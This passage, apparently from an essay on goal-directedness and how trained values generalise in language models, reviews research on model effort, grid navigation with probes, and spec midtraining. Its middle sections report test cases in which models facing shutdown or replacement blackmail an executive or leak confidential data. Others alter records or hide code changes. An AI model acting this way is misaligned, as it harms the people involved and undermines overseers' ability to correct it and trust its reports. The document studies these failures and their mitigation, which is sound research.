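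The models' ranking was roughly the same across tasks. With some exceptions, it also matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This suggests that effort is a fairly general property of a model rather than a result of one particular prompt.

The models that fell short may have been pursuing an end their designers did not specify, such as finishing quickly. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with careful measuring. But they tested only the goal in the prompt, and a habit of measuring each block once would also produce a low score. An experiment based on Ward and colleagues' definition could distinguish the two explanations. If a model could request twenty measurements in a single step, one that had been measuring once to save time should request all twenty, whereas one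 acting from habit might still request only one.

### A key with no door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with an attempt to read a model's internal states. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The map showed the whole grid, so the model did not have to explore.

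The model made more mistakes on grids that were larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence against a simple habit like moving right, which would have made the model do worse when the goal was on the left.

Arghal and colleagues then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67 percent of runs, compared with about 50 percent expected if it had no preference.

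The model was only weakly drawn to the key, since it still reached the goal in nearly 99 percent of the runs with one key and no door. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its training text had given it a slight tendency to collect keys, which nobody had specified and which competed with the instructions.

Arghal and colleagues trained small networks called probes to predict what was in each square from the model's internal activity. The best probes were right about 70 to 75 percent of the time. They usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions but were much less accurate about the walls. The researchers used the probes to draw the map that the model seemed to be working from.

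About 58 percent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on this map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of its mistakes came from a blurred map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This is plausible, but the figure calls for some caution because in an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring the model closer to the goal, so a wrong move has a fair chance of looking right on a slightly different map.

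We also don't know whether the model uses the information that the probes read. When Arghal and colleagues altered its activity in a single layer at the points where the probes worked, its moves did not change. They changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Even a perfect map of where the model represented the goal would not show that it wanted to get there, because a system trying to avoid a square would also need to represent its location.

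### How written values extend to new cases

Developers of language models can specify ends much more fully than a game score does. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced a document describing the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have and the reasons for them. Anthropic trains Claude on this document but accepts that Claude's outputs may not always follow it. No document could list every case a model will meet, so its behaviour in unlisted cases depends largely on how training extends the values to them.

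Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) created a version of the CoinRun problem for language models in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a small model on identical conversations that expressed cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences could reflect a taste for affordable things, a fondness for American culture or just a taste in cheese. The researchers had first trained one copy on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values.

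Li and colleagues then asked both copies about other subjects. The first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both copies had trained on the same cheese conversations, so these alone could not have produced the difference. Training on the documents without the cheese conversations had a weaker effect.

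The same method helped with a much more serious problem called agentic misalignment. In one test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it, and can try to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. One model had a misalignment rate of 48 percent after training only on conversations that demonstrated good behaviour and the reasoning behind it. The rate fell to 5 percent when Li and colleagues first trained the model on documents explaining its intended values, and then on examples of good behaviour.

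They also tried to improve a short list of rules, either by adding more detailed rules or by explaining the reasons for the existing ones. Both reduced misalignment, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify a harmful act. In one model, the rate of this behaviour fell from 20 percent to 12 percent with extra rules and to 2 percent with explanations.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, a model learns that an executive is about to shut it down and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. They often reasoned, much as Omohundro's chess robot would, that a shutdown would prevent them from achieving the goal in their instructions. The blackmail was therefore a means to a specified end, but it went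 against values that Anthropic had tried to teach.

Kutasov and colleagues think this happened because earlier safety training consisted mostly of conversations and did not cover models that act through tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar setting, Claude fell back on what it had learned about AIs from ordinary text, including science fiction. One piece of evidence for this is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one dilemma when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

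They tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged the results over three types of dilemma.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in very similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
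| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last row is the best evidence that values can extend to cases outside the training. In the advice conversations, the model only discussed a dilemma that a person faced, but the training still changed what the model did when it faced a dilemma itself. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution better, the misalignment rate was 19 percent.

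Good results on one test can be misleading. An agent trained on game levels with a coin always at the end did well, but it had learned to go to the end of the level rather than to the coin. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas similar to the tests and almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas.

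Another weakness of the dilemmas as evidence about ends is that they are fictional. Smith and colleagues argue that when researchers place a model in a story that encourages deception, it may be unclear whether the model is trying to deceive anyone or just playing a character. Kutasov and colleagues' own explanation, that Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, makes it hard to dismiss the possibility that Claude was playing a character. A company would want to prevent the blackmail either way, but a tendency to play along with stories might affect a model's behaviour in quite different situations than a desire to avoid being shut down would.

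Other evidence suggests that trained values often fail to carry over. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it behave worse in closely related tests, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AI behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents survived later reinforcement learning. The two groups used different models, documents and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that the method doesn't always work.

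After the improvement on the blackmail tests, Anthropic published a study of new failures in other simulated workplaces, where agents altered records or hid changes to code. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character often generalise poorly, affecting it only in a narrow range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues accept that Claude may act harmfully in situations that their tests don't detect.

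Lindsey adds that newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. This will make it more difficult to tell from a model's own words whether training taught it the intended value or something that only resembled it.

### What rationality requires when a new option appears

Standard theories of rational choice don't cover how an ideal agent should extend its attitudes to something it has never thought of. Decision theorists have developed theories of growing awareness to address this question.

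The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed an influential theory of this kind in 2013. They define a state of the world by which outcome each action would have. Two actions and two outcomes give four states, and discovering a third outcome raises the number to nine. Their main rule, called reverse Bayesianism, is that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities.

Suppose a traveller thinks her train has a 75 percent chance of being on time and a 25 percent chance of being late, and then learns that the operator might cancel it. If she gives cancellation a 20 percent chance, the other two figures fall to 60 and 20 percent, so the train is still three times as likely to be on time as late. She also keeps her ranking of the old outcomes. But the theory doesn't specify how bad a cancellation would be. She has to work that out from something else, such as how much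 she wants to get home tonight.

The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson deny that reverse Bayesianism is a general requirement of rationality, because a new possibility can change how likely the old ones seem relative to each other. In one of their examples, your partner says she has to work late, but you see her go into your best friend's house and conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning your surprise party. You now have less reason to believe in the affair, even compared with other explanations you had already considered.

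Steele and Stefánsson also distinguish discovering a new possibility from dividing a familiar one more finely. CoinRun resembles the second case. During training, finishing a level always meant reaching both the coin and the end. Moving the coin divides this into two outcomes, and the value of both together doesn't determine the value of either alone. The network may be too simple for a theory of rational preference to apply to it, but people can be in the same position. Someone who has always enjoyed Sunday lunch with her parents may not know whether she goes for the food or the company until one of them is missing.

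A defender of the middle reading could say that an agent in this position forms a new preference, and that its old goal didn't cover the new option. It can be hard to tell whether a person has formed a new preference or discovered one they already had. But the defender's account is less plausible for the two models trained on the same cheese conversations. Anyone who knew which documents each model was trained on could have predicted how their answers about art and politics would differ before asking them anything.
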